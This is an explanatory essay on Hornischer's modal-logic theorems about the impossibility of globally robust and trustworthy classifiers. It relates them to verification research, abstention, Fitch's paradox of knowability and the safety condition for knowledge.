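An input space X is path-connected if a continuous path inside X joins any two of its inputs. For images, this means that one picture can turn gradually into any other while every picture on the way also belongs to X. Theorem 1 of Hornischer then reads, for any distance ε > 0:

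If X is path-connected and φ → □φ is true at every input, then φ is true at every input or at none.

1. Suppose that φ → □φ is true at every input and that φ is true at s. Let t be any other input.
2. Choose a path from s to t, and mark inputs s₀ = s, s₁, …, s_N = t along it, each closer than ε to the next.
3. Since φ is true at s₀, so is □φ. The input s₁ is near s₀, so φ is true at s₁.
4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂ and so on, until φ is true at t.

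Step 2 works because a continuous path on a closed time interval is uniformly continuous. For some δ > 0, any two times less than δ apart correspond to inputs less than ε apart, so marking the path at equal time intervals shorter than δ is enough. The path has to be continuous in the metric that defines □, which is automatic for L2, L∞ and every other norm. Hornischer's wording allows any metric, which is slightly too broad. For example, if all distinct inputs are at distance 1 from each other and ε = 0.5, no two distinct inputs are within ε of each other, so every φ is robust.

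In the running example with ε = 1, take the walk 7.2, 6.3, 5.4. The classifier outputs "high" at 7.2 and at every input less than 1 away, including 6.3. If *high* → □*high* were also true at 6.3, the output at 5.4 would have to be "high". It is "low", so the formula fails at 6.3. Any walk from a "high" input to a "low" one contains such a failure, at the last "high" input before the output changes. A walk between two "high" inputs may not reveal a failure. For example, the walk 8, 8.9, 9.8 steps over the pocket.

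With ε = 0.01, the walk from 7.2 to 5.4 needs at least 181 steps, and robustness still fails at one of them. But the "high" inputs that are not robust have a total length of only 0.03, compared with 3 when ε was 1. The theorem guarantees that failures exist and does not determine how common they are.

### Which similarity relations the theorem covers

The proof uses distance only to find the chain of inputs, so, as Hornischer notes, it works for any similarity relation in which a chain of related inputs leads from any input to any other. In the loan example, changing one feature at a time links (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) through (1, 0, 0). If changing a single feature never changed the bank's decision, the bank would have to accept everybody or nobody. Digital images are linked in the same way if ε is larger than one brightness level. If ε is smaller, each image is near only itself, and □φ is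 equivalent to φ.

The argument requires a chain that runs in the right direction. When an attacker can only raise the gauge's reading, no chain leads from a high reading down to a low one, so a classifier that outputs "high" exactly when the reading is above 8.6 can be globally robust for "high" without being constant. The relation "shows the same scene as" also allows a globally robust classifier that isn't constant, because it never links pictures of different scenes. In general, if the inputs fall into clusters with no chain between them, a globally robust φ must be constant within each cluster but can differ between clusters.

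A radius that varies with the input can also avoid this problem. Suppose "nearby" at an input s between 6 and 7.2 means "closer than s − 6". A walk from 7.2 can go to 6.1 in one step, but its next step must be shorter than 0.1, and it never reaches 6. This works only if the radius becomes arbitrarily small, because if it stayed above some r > 0 at every φ-input, steps shorter than r would complete the walk. The some-distance reading of □ relies on the radius being able to shrink in this way.

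### Feeling cold without being able to know it

Hornischer compares the proof with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's 2000 argument about self-knowledge. Somebody feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and warms up so slowly that hardly anything changes from one millisecond to the next. A state is luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are. If feeling cold were luminous, this person would be in a position to know at dawn that they feel cold. Knowledge has to be reliable, so they would also have to feel cold a millisecond later, when their situation is almost the same. Repeating this step all morning implies that they feel cold at noon, which is false. So feeling cold is not luminous, and at some moment the person feels cold without being in a position to know it.

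If φ stands for "feels cold" and □ for "is in a position to know that", luminosity is φ → □φ. The weakest step in the argument against luminosity is the one from □φ at one moment to φ at the next. It depends on a philosophical claim about what reliability requires, and anyone who rejects that claim can still accept luminosity. The theorem about classifiers doesn't depend on such a claim, because the corresponding step follows from how □ is defined for classifiers.

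### Is the space of realistic inputs connected?

If X contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, it is connected, because the straight line between any two images stays in X. Verifiers usually work with this space. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, explain that restricting a global property to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist, so their property also covers meaningless noise.

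Hornischer's X contains only realistic images. He finds it plausible that X is connected but does not argue for it, because his general theorem does not need the assumption. Handwritten digits and photographs both give good reasons to agree with him. A handwritten 1 becomes a 7 as its top bar grows, and people write bars of every length. If dim and black photographs count as realistic, the set of all photographs is also connected. A photograph of any scene darkens to black as the light fades, and from black the light can come up on any other scene.

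Some measurements seem to point the other way. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, examined four image datasets. For each training image and each test image, they found the closest training image of a different class under L∞. These are the smallest distances, next to the ε that experiments on each dataset typically use:

| Dataset | Training to training | Test to training | Usual ε |
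|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For SVHN, they first removed a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two other noisy images.

All the distances exceed 2ε, and Yang and colleagues prove that this separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. Suppose x belongs to class p and x′ is closer than ε to x. Since the classes are at least 2ε apart, x′ is farther than ε from every member of any other class, so the classifier assigns it to p. This is compatible with Theorem 1, because the classifier still has a decision boundary in the space of all images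 and is not robust near it. The boundary runs halfway between the classes, where there are no data.

The measurements do not show that realistic images of different classes are separated, because the smallest distance between images in any finite set of distinct images is positive. In the running example, the two true classes meet at 5. Yet if 1,000 readings are drawn uniformly at random from the range, the closest readings on either side of 5 will be about 0.02 apart on average, and the classes will look well separated at ε = 0.001.

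Samples of images are sparser still. Moving a one-pixel-wide white line sideways by a pixel changes the image by 1 under L∞, which is more than the 0.737 between different digits in MNIST. Images of a single class are therefore probably far apart as well, and most gaps in the sample are weak evidence of gaps in the full range of possible images. If X consisted only of images more than ε apart, every classifier would be globally robust on it, even one that gave each image a fixed, randomly chosen label. The hand-altered digits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues are more direct evidence. People saw most of them as a different digit at an L∞ distance of 0.4, so recognisable digits of different classes can be much closer than the dataset suggests, though 0.4 is still more than 2ε.

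Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the underlying distribution. They conclude only that close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a good reason to expect that classifiers can achieve high robust accuracy on those test sets. It does not prevent Theorem 1 from applying, because a single chain of realistic images is enough, however rare those images are.

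Separation also matters for other impossibility results, which derive adversarial examples from the way probability spreads out in high-dimensional spaces. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), those results do not apply to data concentrated in small regions, but concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Concentration is sufficient if the classes are also separated.

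### Letting the classifier abstain

A black photograph has no right class, and neither does a drawing halfway between a 1 and a 7. It makes sense to decline to answer on such inputs, as the classifiers of Leino and colleagues can. With *abstain* for the output ⊥, their version of global robustness amounts to requiring, at every input and for every ordinary class p,

p → □(p ∨ *abstain*).

Suppose the classifier in the running example abstains on (5.5, 6.5] and on the pocket [8.5, 8.6] and otherwise behaves as before. The largest "low" input is 5.5 and every "high" input is above 6.5, so no "low" input is within 1 of a "high" one. The formula therefore holds everywhere for both classes with ε = 1, although the classifier is not constant.

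Theorem 1 still applies to the new classifier. For example, *high* → □*high* fails at 7 because the classifier abstains at 6.4. But the new requirement does not have the form φ → □φ, so the walk no longer works. The output at 7.2 is "high", so the classifier must output "high" or abstain at 6.3. It abstains, and that abstention does not restrict the output at 5.4.

The drawback is that the classifier gives no answer on 11% of the range. The original output was wrong on slightly more than half of that part and right on the rest, which lies between 6 and 6.5. The errors between 5 and 5.5 remain. Answering only where the original classifier is robust at distance ε/2 would leave almost twice as much of the range unanswered, because that rule gives no answer near the pocket, even though both sides of it have the same class. Improving on that rule requires knowing where the pocket is.

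Abstention also makes ordinary robustness rarer. □*high* was true on [7, 7.5] and [9.6, 10], but it is now true only at 7.5 and on [9.6, 10]. An attacker can no longer turn "high" into "low" with a change smaller than 1, but lowering an input of 7 by 0.6 still makes the classifier abstain. Whether that is acceptable depends on what can be done after it abstains, since a doctor can take a second look at a scan but a car approaching a stop sign has less time.

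In a real network, Leino and colleagues add an extra score for abstaining. Let j be the top class and i a rival, with scores yⱼ and yᵢ. The program computes constants Kⱼ and Kᵢ that limit how much each score can change per unit of distance. Within distance ε, the rival can gain at most Kᵢε and the top class can lose at most Kⱼε. The extra score is therefore the largest value of

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

over all rivals i, and the network abstains if this exceeds yⱼ. Training treats abstention as a wrong answer on every image, which encourages the network to be both correct and robust.

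On CIFAR-10 with an L2 distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but the method could certify none of them. The network trained to abstain classified 77.0% correctly when its abstentions were ignored, and 58.4% were both correct and certified. It therefore withheld a correct answer on 18.6% of the images, in addition to the accuracy it had lost in training. On MNIST, the certified share was 95.7% at an L2 distance of 0.3 but 62.8% at 1.58. If Yang and colleagues are right about the data, better training could recover much of the lost accuracy.

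### Confidence as a criterion

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the original classifier and require robustness only where it is confident, meaning that the top score leads every other by at least δ. If c means "the classifier is confident here", the requirement is (p ∧ c) → □p. Their program searches for the smallest δ at which this holds for a given class and type of change. In one test, it found the exact confidence above which blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the middle of an MNIST image could not change the classification from 2 to 3.

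In the running example, the score can serve as the confidence in "high". With ε = 1, the smallest sufficient δ is 3.96, the score at 9.6. Because confidence is only a rough guide to distance from the boundary, the requirement does not cover the inputs from 7 to 7.5, which are robustly "high" but have scores of at most 2.4.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this requirement too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and after a small change it is 60% confident that it shows a cat. If the user rejects every answer below 80% anyway, the second answer does no harm. They therefore restrict only pairs in which both outputs are confident:

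(p ∧ c) → □(c → p).

If the classifier abstains whenever it is not confident, this is the same requirement as the one by Leino and colleagues. Unlike them, Athavale and colleagues verify it for existing networks over the whole input space. Their method handles layers of up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the previous method, but these networks are still far smaller than those for which verifiers can prove local robustness.

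### Does the theorem undermine local certificates?

Izza and Marques-Silva, in the 2025 version of *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, draw much more sweeping conclusions from nearly the same fact. They argue in three steps, for any classifier with real-valued inputs and more than one class:

- It is not globally robust, whatever ε is.
- There is an input at which it is not locally robust, whatever ε is.
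- Its robustness therefore cannot be certified.

They conclude that any result of the verification competition that indicates a network is robust is "necessarily incorrect".

The first two statements are true. In the running example, the classifier outputs "low" at 6 and "high" at inputs arbitrarily close to 6, so no ε works there. The third depends on what "certified" means. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition from an earlier paper, which calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee that its prediction is constant "within some set around" that input. The original wording lets the set vary between inputs, but they formalise it with a single ε. Even if the radius can vary, the input 6 is a counterexample as long as the radius must be positive. A simple fix is for the classifier to abstain at the exact ties 6, 8.5 and 8.6. Every input that gets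 an answer then has some ball around it with the same answer, though near the boundary that ball may be too small to be useful.

The conclusion about the competition does not follow. Because U(p → □p) is false, p holds without □p at some input, but this does not make □p false anywhere else. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier switches classes at about 0.6946, and 0.7 is one of its training inputs. With ε = 0.005, the classifier is locally robust at 0.7 even though it fails at the boundary. A competition query concerns a specific region, such as the ball around one image, and a correct proof settles the query for that region. Such proofs do not justify describing the whole network as robust, and the criticism of that description is fair.

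Izza and Marques-Silva are also right that certifying a sample of test images gives no absolute guarantee for new ones. The certified share is a statistical estimate, and it may be wrong if the inputs change after deployment. They also reject limiting the guarantee to a fixed list of inputs, because nobody would need machine learning if the inputs were known in advance. The network by Leino and colleagues avoids both problems by checking each input as it arrives and abstaining if it cannot certify its answer. The test set is then needed only to predict how often the network will answer. A user can also monitor whether the decisions made so far are consistent on nearby inputs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves that such consistency is a weaker property than global robustness, so a classifier can have it despite Theorem 1.

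The 2023 version of the paper called attempts at certification "necessarily futile", while the 2025 version says that they "can be ineffective". Both versions use the verifier Marabou to search for two nearby inputs that a network classifies differently. In the 2025 version, Marabou found such inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.001 for three of the five networks, in under a minute each. It ran out of time after an hour on the other two, which the team tested only at 0.1. The pairs confirm that these three networks have decision boundaries, but because the search allowed any input, they don't show how close those boundaries are to a realistic image.

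## The impossibility theorem for robustness and trustworthiness

Theorem 1 assumes the fixed-distance reading of □, or at least a similarity relation that links all inputs through chains, so a better definition of robustness might avoid its conclusion. Theorem 2, Hornischer's main result, is meant to cover every definition. It leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined, assumes four principles about them, and concludes that trustworthy behaviour cannot have a decision boundary.

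### Reasoning about □ without defining it

Before possible-worlds semantics existed, logicians studied necessity by writing down the laws it should obey. Hornischer treats robustness in the same way. Write ⊢ φ for "φ is a law of the model's behaviour", which means that the model shows φ on every input. The truth condition of □φ stays open, and the laws only have to meet four axioms:

- A1: Every propositional tautology is a law, and if φ and φ → ψ are laws, so is ψ.
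- A2: □(φ ∧ ψ) → (□φ ∧ □ψ) is a law, and if φ ↔ ψ is a law, so is □φ ↔ □ψ.
- A3: If φ is a law, so is Uφ, and if φ → ψ is a law, so is Eφ → Eψ.
- A4: No contradiction is a law.

These assumptions are weaker than those of most modal logics. They include neither K nor the step from □φ and □ψ to □(φ ∧ ψ), which fails if "robustly" means "with high probability". A law about one class also may not hold for another. For example, a network may be robust whenever it outputs 2 but not whenever it outputs 7, so p₂ → □p₂ can be a law when p₇ → □p₇ is not.

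A world can include more than an input. If it consists of an input and the network's weights (the constants set by training), □p₂ can require the output to stay 2 when the weights change slightly, as they would if training had used the same data in a different order. Hornischer also allows worlds that include the training data or the distribution of inputs the model receives in use.

T is the set of trustworthy behaviours. For p₂ to be in T, it must be reasonable, whenever the network outputs 2, to trust that the image shows a 2. It is harder to say what trust means for more complex sentences, and Hornischer doubts that anyone can give a complete definition. T therefore remains a variable, and the theorem applies to any set of sentences that satisfies the principles.

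### The four principles

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Factivity | ⊢ □φ → φ, for every sentence φ |
| Robustness | ⊢ φ → □φ, for every φ in T |
| Countermodels | ⊢ ¬φ → E□¬φ, for every φ in T |
| Moore-closure | for every φ in T, some sentence in T is equivalent to φ ∨ □¬φ |

Factivity is law T under another name, so it holds whenever every input counts as similar to itself. The theorem needs only a weaker form, for φ in T:

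- □φ → ◇φ: φ and its absence are never both robust at the same input.
- □◇φ → ◇φ: if it is robustly the case that a small change could produce φ, then a small change could produce φ.

Both follow from Factivity. The weaker form matters for the probabilistic reading, because a behaviour can be very likely among similar inputs but absent at the input itself.

The Robustness principle requires every trustworthy behaviour to be globally robust. Hornischer supports it with the 2019 guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which list robustness among the requirements for trustworthy AI. The idea is that nobody should rely on the output "stop" if a sticker can change it.

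Countermodels is a minimal demand for falsifiability. For the class "7", it requires only that some image, perhaps a clearly written 2 or a black square, be robustly not a 7. If every image could be perturbed into a "7", the network would be a poor detector of 7s. The principle still allows some images to be non-robustly not a 7, such as an image on the boundary between a 1 and a 7 that the network does not classify as a 7 but would if the top bar were slightly longer.

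Moore-closure concerns the no-trick statement φ ∨ □¬φ, which means that φ is true or no small change can make it true. The statement is false exactly when φ is false but a small change could make it true. Hornischer argues that we should trust the output 2 only with some reason to think that the network cannot easily be tricked into giving it, and that the same reason makes the no-trick statement trustworthy.

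### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 states that if the laws satisfy A1 to A4 and T satisfies the four principles, then ⊢ □φ ↔ ◇φ for every φ in T.

Hornischer calls this triviality. If one input similar to a given input has φ, then all of them do. So either φ or ¬φ is robust at every input, and there is no boundary with φ on one side and ¬φ on the other.

The proof first shows that the absence of a trustworthy behaviour is always robust:

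1. Take any φ in T, and suppose that at some input the model does not show φ but a small change could produce it. Then ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ is true there.
2. By Moore-closure, T contains a sentence ψ equivalent to φ ∨ □¬φ. The formula in step 1 is the negation of this, so ¬ψ is true at the input.
3. By Countermodels, applied to ψ, there is an input t, possibly a different one, where □¬ψ is true.
4. By A2, □¬ψ is equivalent to □(¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ), which implies both □¬φ and □¬□¬φ. Both are therefore true at t.
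5. By Factivity, □¬□¬φ implies ¬□¬φ. (This is the weak form □◇φ → ◇φ, since ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ.)
6. So □¬φ and ¬□¬φ are both true at t. By A1 and A3, no contradiction is true anywhere, so the supposition in step 1 was false.
7. It follows that ⊢ ¬φ → □¬φ, or equivalently ⊢ ◇φ → φ.

Robustness gives φ → □φ, and Factivity gives □φ → ◇φ. Together with step 7, these give ◇φ → φ → □φ → ◇φ, so ◇φ, φ and □φ are equivalent.

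The running example with ε = 1 illustrates steps 3 to 6. The classifier outputs "low" at 5.5 but "high" at 6.4, so the no-trick statement for *high* is false at 5.5. For that statement, Countermodels requires an input t such that every input near t gets "low" and also has a "high" input near it. No such t exists, because t is near itself and would therefore need a "high" input nearby, while every input near t gets "low". *low* and ◇*high* can each be robust at different inputs, since □*low* is true at 3 and □◇*high* is true at 8.55.

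### Fitch's paradox of knowability

Steps 1 to 7 adapt an argument about knowledge that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose that every truth can be known, and that p is a truth nobody ever knows, such as how many leaves a certain tree had on a day when nobody counted. Then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is also true, so somebody could know it. That person would know p and would also know that nobody ever knows p. But only truths can be known, so nobody would know p, which is a contradiction. So if every truth can be known, every truth is known by somebody at some time.

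Philosophers call a sentence such as "p, but nobody knows it" a Moore sentence. It can be true, but nobody can know it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the argument to a referee's report that Fitch received in 1945. The referee was identified in 2005 as the logician Alonzo Church. Fitch was working on a theory of value, according to which something is valuable to a person if there is a truth that would make them desire it if they knew it. The argument became well known after 1976 as an objection to verificationism, the view that every truth can be verified. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that people could in principle find out every truth, because it concludes that they would then already know every truth, which hardly anyone believes. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof contains a mistake, and if so, where.

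Hornischer replaces knowledge with robustness and "it is possible that" with "at some input":

| Fitch | Hornischer |
|---|---|
| Kp: somebody knows that p | □φ: the model robustly shows φ |
| it is possible that | E: at some input |
| every truth can be known | Countermodels: if φ is absent somewhere, it is robustly absent somewhere |
| p ∧ ¬Kp (Moore sentence) | ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ: φ is absent, but not robustly |
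| every truth is known | ¬φ → □¬φ: wherever φ is absent, it is robustly absent |

The main difference is that Fitch's assumption applies to every truth, while Countermodels applies only to the absence of behaviours in T. Moore-closure is therefore needed to bring in the Moore sentence, which Fitch's assumption covers automatically. Fitch's conclusion, "every truth is known", is also absurd in itself, whereas "wherever the network does not output 7, it robustly does not output 7" describes an ideal network. This second conclusion becomes a problem only when combined with facts about the input space.

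### All four principles on the fixed-distance reading

Let □ have the fixed-distance reading, and let T contain every globally robust behaviour, that is, every φ for which φ → □φ is true at every input. All four principles then hold:

- Factivity is law T, which holds on this reading.
- Robustness holds because of how T was chosen.
- For Countermodels, take φ in T and an input s without φ. If some s′ near s had φ, then φ would be robust at s′. Since distance is symmetric, s is near s′, so s would have φ after all. Hence no input near s has φ, and s itself is an input where □¬φ is true.
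- For Moore-closure, the previous argument shows that ¬φ → □¬φ is true everywhere. So φ ∨ □¬φ is true everywhere too, which makes it globally robust and puts it in T.

By Theorem 2, □φ ↔ ◇φ is then true at every input for every φ in T. So φ is constant within each cluster of inputs linked by steps shorter than ε, which is the same result that the walks from input to input give. If all inputs form one cluster, this result is Theorem 1.

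Triviality in this sense can be desirable. Suppose the gauge in the running example can only return readings from 0 to 4 and from 6.5 to 8. With ε = 1, these readings form two clusters. The classifier outputs "low" on one and "high" on the other, so it is globally robust and still useful. Hornischer grants that triviality is harmless when the data are well separated. He objects that the result applies to every system, including those for tasks where inputs of different classes lie within ε of each other.

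He also takes the fixed-distance reading to corroborate the principles, since they all come out true on the most straightforward definition. This is weak support. On this reading, Robustness and law B are enough for triviality, without Fitch's argument. Robustness gives φ → □φ, and hence ◇φ → ◇□φ. Adding B in the form ◇□φ → φ yields ◇φ → ◇□φ → φ → □φ. Countermodels and Moore-closure hold only because the behaviours in T are already trivial. They would hold on any reading with Factivity on which □φ ↔ ◇φ is true everywhere for each φ in T, provided T also contains a tautology. Independent support would require a reading on which something non-trivial is robust, and on any such reading at least one of the principles must fail.

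### Giving up Countermodels

No one appears to have published a reply to Theorem 2. Hornischer would rather give up a principle than accept triviality, and Countermodels is the one that fails on both the some-distance and the probabilistic readings.

Under either reading, there is a good reason to give up Countermodels. The examples that support it, such as a clear 2 that is robustly not a 7, concern class statements, but the proof applies it to the no-trick statement. By steps 4 to 6, a no-trick statement is never robustly false at any input, whatever the classifier does. Countermodels can therefore hold for this statement only if the statement is never false, which means that nobody can trick the model at any input. This is a much stronger requirement than falsifiability. A larger set of worlds does not help either. If each world includes a network as well as an input, it is easier to find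 a world that is robustly not a 7, but there is still no world where a no-trick statement is robustly false.

Two well-known responses to Fitch's paradox restrict the claim that every truth can be known, and both have a counterpart here. The philosopher Neil Tennant applies the claim only to statements that can be known without contradiction. One could likewise apply Countermodels only to behaviours whose absence can be robust without contradiction. This restriction excludes the no-trick statement, so the proof stops at step 3.

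According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that Tennant's only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. The complaint has less force for classifiers, because it makes little sense to ask for a clear counterexample to a sentence that logically cannot have one. Williamson has also constructed contrived statements that, in his view, pass Tennant's test and still lead to a contradiction (Tennant disputes that they pass). The counterparts of these statements for classifiers would cause no problem unless somebody had a reason to put them in T. Another objection relies on the principle that whatever can be known is true. The counterpart of this principle, E□φ → φ, would mean that an output that is robust at one input occurs at every input, which nobody wants.

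Michael Dummett's restriction is tighter. He claims only that true basic statements can be known, and he defines the truth of complex statements in terms of basic ones. Restricting Countermodels to class statements would also block the proof, but it would exclude "leopard or jaguar" for no good reason, since a photograph of a bus can be robustly neither.

### Giving up Moore-closure

The argument for Moore-closure proves too much. If we have good reason to think that nobody can trick the model into φ, the no-trick statement φ ∨ □¬φ should be true at every input. Together with Robustness, this gives □φ ∨ □¬φ at every input, which is already triviality. But anyone who accepts a classifier with a decision boundary accepts that a small change can produce φ at some inputs.

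Moore-closure can fail while the other principles hold if the attacker can only raise the gauge's reading, and by less than 1. Suppose again that the classifier outputs "high" exactly when the reading is above 8.6, and let *high* be the only behaviour in T. Factivity and Robustness hold as before, and Countermodels holds because no permitted change to a reading of 5 produces "high".

But *high* is not trivial, because at 8 the output is "low" and some permitted changes make it "high". The no-trick statement is true at 7.5 but false at 7.9, which the attacker can reach from 7.5, so it is not robust and cannot belong to T. Whether *high* deserves trust depends on the application. One-way robustness may be enough for a malware detector, but an attacker can still cause false alarms, and anyone who worries about those will agree with Hornischer.

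The newest proposed solution to Fitch's paradox takes a similar approach. In *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, Fan (2026) attributes the error to the assumption that whenever two propositions are in the range of "every truth", their conjunction is too. On this account, people can understand "p, and nobody knows that p", but cannot coherently hold it as a candidate for knowledge, so the claim that every truth can be known does not cover it. Fan constructs a three-state model in which every truth in the permitted range can be known, but some are unknown. The model's accessibility relation for knowledge is one-way, as in the gauge example.

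Fan's restriction is based on the limits of finite minds, which have no bearing on what a classifier does. But Hornischer's theorem already makes the range explicit as the set T, so doubting that a sentence is trustworthy is enough reason to leave it out of T, without any theory of propositions.

Fan also discusses an older proposal by the logician Greg Restall, who weakens the claim that every truth can be known. In his version, every truth is equivalent to a conjunction whose parts can each be known, though perhaps not together. The corresponding version of Countermodels would allow the parts of a false no-trick statement to be robust at different inputs. The running example satisfies this version for *high*, since □*low* holds at 3 and □◇*high* holds at 8.55.

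### Changing the logic or the content

Other responses to Fitch keep the principle that every truth is knowable and change the rules of inference. In intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to the possibility of proof, the double negation of a statement does not always imply the statement. Fitch's argument then shows only that no truth is unknown, not that every truth is known. The corresponding result for classifiers would be ¬φ → ¬¬□¬φ instead of ¬φ → □¬φ.

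This would suit a reading on which □φ is true only once somebody has a certificate for it. It is harder to motivate when □φ is about whether an adversarial example exists, because the network's outputs determine that whether or not anybody has checked. Even for knowledge, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most philosophers find the intuitionistic response insufficient by itself.

Paraconsistent logics tolerate some contradictions. The philosopher JC Beall argues that a complete description of human knowledge may contain one, and cites the sentence "This sentence is unknown", which is provably both known and unknown. The modal language for classifiers has no sentences that refer to themselves, so there is no comparable evidence that a behaviour could be both robust and not robust at the same input. Hornischer also mentions relevant logics, which require a closer connection between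 premises and conclusion, but leaves their use here an open question.

Dorothy Edgington changes what is known from p to the claim that p is true in the actual situation. Her principle is that if p is actually true, somebody in some possible situation could know that claim. The knower then need not be in the situation where nobody knows p. Critics ask how a person in a merely possible situation could think about this particular actual one.

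For classifiers, the counterpart of Edgington's principle is that if φ is absent at s, then "φ is absent at s" is robust at some input t. This holds automatically on the fixed-distance reading, because whether φ is absent at s does not depend on t. That avoids the paradox, but it also removes the requirement of a clear counterexample.

None of these changes to Countermodels or Moore-closure avoids triviality on the fixed-distance reading, where Robustness and law B alone produce it. The changes help only where similarity is one-way or □ has some other truth condition. Dropping only Robustness does not avoid triviality on the fixed-distance reading either. Steps 1 to 7 do not use Robustness, and from ◇φ → φ, law B gives φ → □◇φ → □φ, so Robustness follows from the other three principles.

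### Trustworthy behaviour and knowledge

The philosophical motivation for the Robustness principle is that trustworthy behaviour relates to behaviour as knowledge relates to belief. If a sticker can change a well-trained classifier's correct output, that output resembles a belief that is true and justified but is not knowledge. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such beliefs lack, which is why Hornischer expects no crisp definition of trustworthiness.

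According to the popular safety condition, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong. In the standard example, Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, somebody reads 8:14 from a clock that stopped exactly a day ago. Their belief is true, but they would have been wrong if they had looked a minute later. Hornischer presents Robustness as the counterpart of this condition.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the safety condition directly to classifiers. On this view, an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The paper's main example is a network that detects Covid in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different sources, and the network learned to use the space above the patient's shoulders. It may be right most of the time, but a healthy patient positioned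 differently could easily have received the same diagnosis as a sick one.

An output p is safe if it is correct in all similar cases where the classifier still outputs p. With p⁺ for "the ground truth is p", this is □(p → p⁺), whereas Robustness requires □p. The running example with ε = 1 separates the two:

- At 8, the output "high" is safe but not robust. The pocket of "low" outputs is nearby, but every nearby input that gets "high" really is high.
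- At 4.5, the output "low" is robust but not safe, because of the error at 5.3.

The difference also affects the impossibility result. Requiring safety wherever p occurs means that p → □(p → p⁺) is true at every input. On the fixed-distance reading, this holds exactly when p → p⁺ is true at every input, which means that the classifier never outputs p wrongly. A classifier with a decision boundary can satisfy this requirement, and *high* does in the running example, so the impossibility result does not hold on this reading. The requirement is still strict, since a single wrong output of p anywhere violates it.

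Vandenburgh also doubts that distance between images measures how easily things could have been different. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes very many pixels but changes little in the world. Conversely, a hacker might replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's. The distance between the copy and the sick patient's X-ray is zero, but a great deal would have to go differently for the swap to happen.

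Vandenburgh rejects full adversarial robustness as a condition of trust for the same reason. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know a zebra when they see one, even though a motivated trickster could fool people by disguising mules as zebras. Trust in a classifier depends on whether such tricks are likely where it is used, and keeping attackers away from the input can be as good as making the network robust. The paper makes an exception for inputs that nobody can secure, such as social media posts. Road signs seem to belong in the same category, because anybody can put a sticker on one. For a scanner inside a hospital, Vandenburgh's argument is a good reason to reject the Robustness principle if "similar" means "within a norm ball".

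The safety condition also appears in the debate about systems that generate text. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard argues that such systems are an unsafe source of information and that trusting them therefore does not lead to knowledge.

### Explainability

The theorem never defines □, so it also applies to other interpretations of the symbol. Hornischer suggests reading □φ as "we can explain why the model shows φ on this input". Let T contain every behaviour that can be explained wherever it occurs. Robustness then holds by the choice of T, and Factivity requires explanations to be faithful, because an explanation of why the model shows φ is wrong if the model does not show φ.

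Moore-closure follows if □φ → □□φ holds. Hornischer defends this law by arguing that someone who can explain φ can also explain why φ is explainable, by pointing to the explanation. Given the law, φ and □¬φ are each explainable wherever they are true, and by A2 so is φ ∨ □¬φ.

Triviality would mean that, at every input, one can explain either why the model shows φ or why it does not. Hornischer considers this too much to expect and concludes that Countermodels must fail. Some explainable behaviour must then be absent at some input, although nobody can explain its absence at any input, which Hornischer presents as a paradox.

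The proof shows that a rather special behaviour is enough to produce this result. One example is "the network outputs 7, or we can explain why it does not". This behaviour is absent when the network does not output 7 and nobody can explain why. Explaining its absence would require explaining why the network does not output 7, but then the behaviour would be present. So the result does not imply that the absence of an ordinary output, such as 7, is ever beyond explanation everywhere.

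The conclusion also depends on what counts as an explanation. Every decision, and the absence of any decision, has an abductive explanation like those in the loan example, because fixing all the features guarantees it. With this kind of explanation, all four principles hold, and triviality means only that everything the classifier does has an explanation.

With stricter notions, A2 becomes doubtful. Under A2, logically equivalent behaviours are equally explainable, but an explanation can be relevant to one description of a behaviour and not to another. Hornischer proposes truthmaker semantics as a possible formal account of explanation. In that framework, a state makes a sentence true only if it contains exactly the information needed, such as the part of an image that mattered most for the output. Logically equivalent sentences can then differ in what makes them true, so the theorem might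 not apply to such an account.

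## Robustness at some distance: topological semantics and robust implication

The chain argument behind Theorem 1 needs steps that never become arbitrarily short. Hornischer's second reading of □ blocks it by letting the distance depend on the input. Any positive distance is enough:

- M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if there is some ε > 0 such that M, s′ ⊨ φ for every s′ in X with d(s, s′) < ε.

The other clauses stay the same. In the running example, □*high* is now true at 8.45, because every input less than 0.05 away also gets "high". It is even true at 6.001, where the safe distance is only 0.001.

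| Sentence | True at fixed distance 1 on | True at some distance on |
|---|---|---|
| □*high* | [7, 7.5] and [9.6, 10] | (6, 8.5) and (8.6, 10] |
| □□*high* | nowhere | (6, 8.5) and (8.6, 10] |
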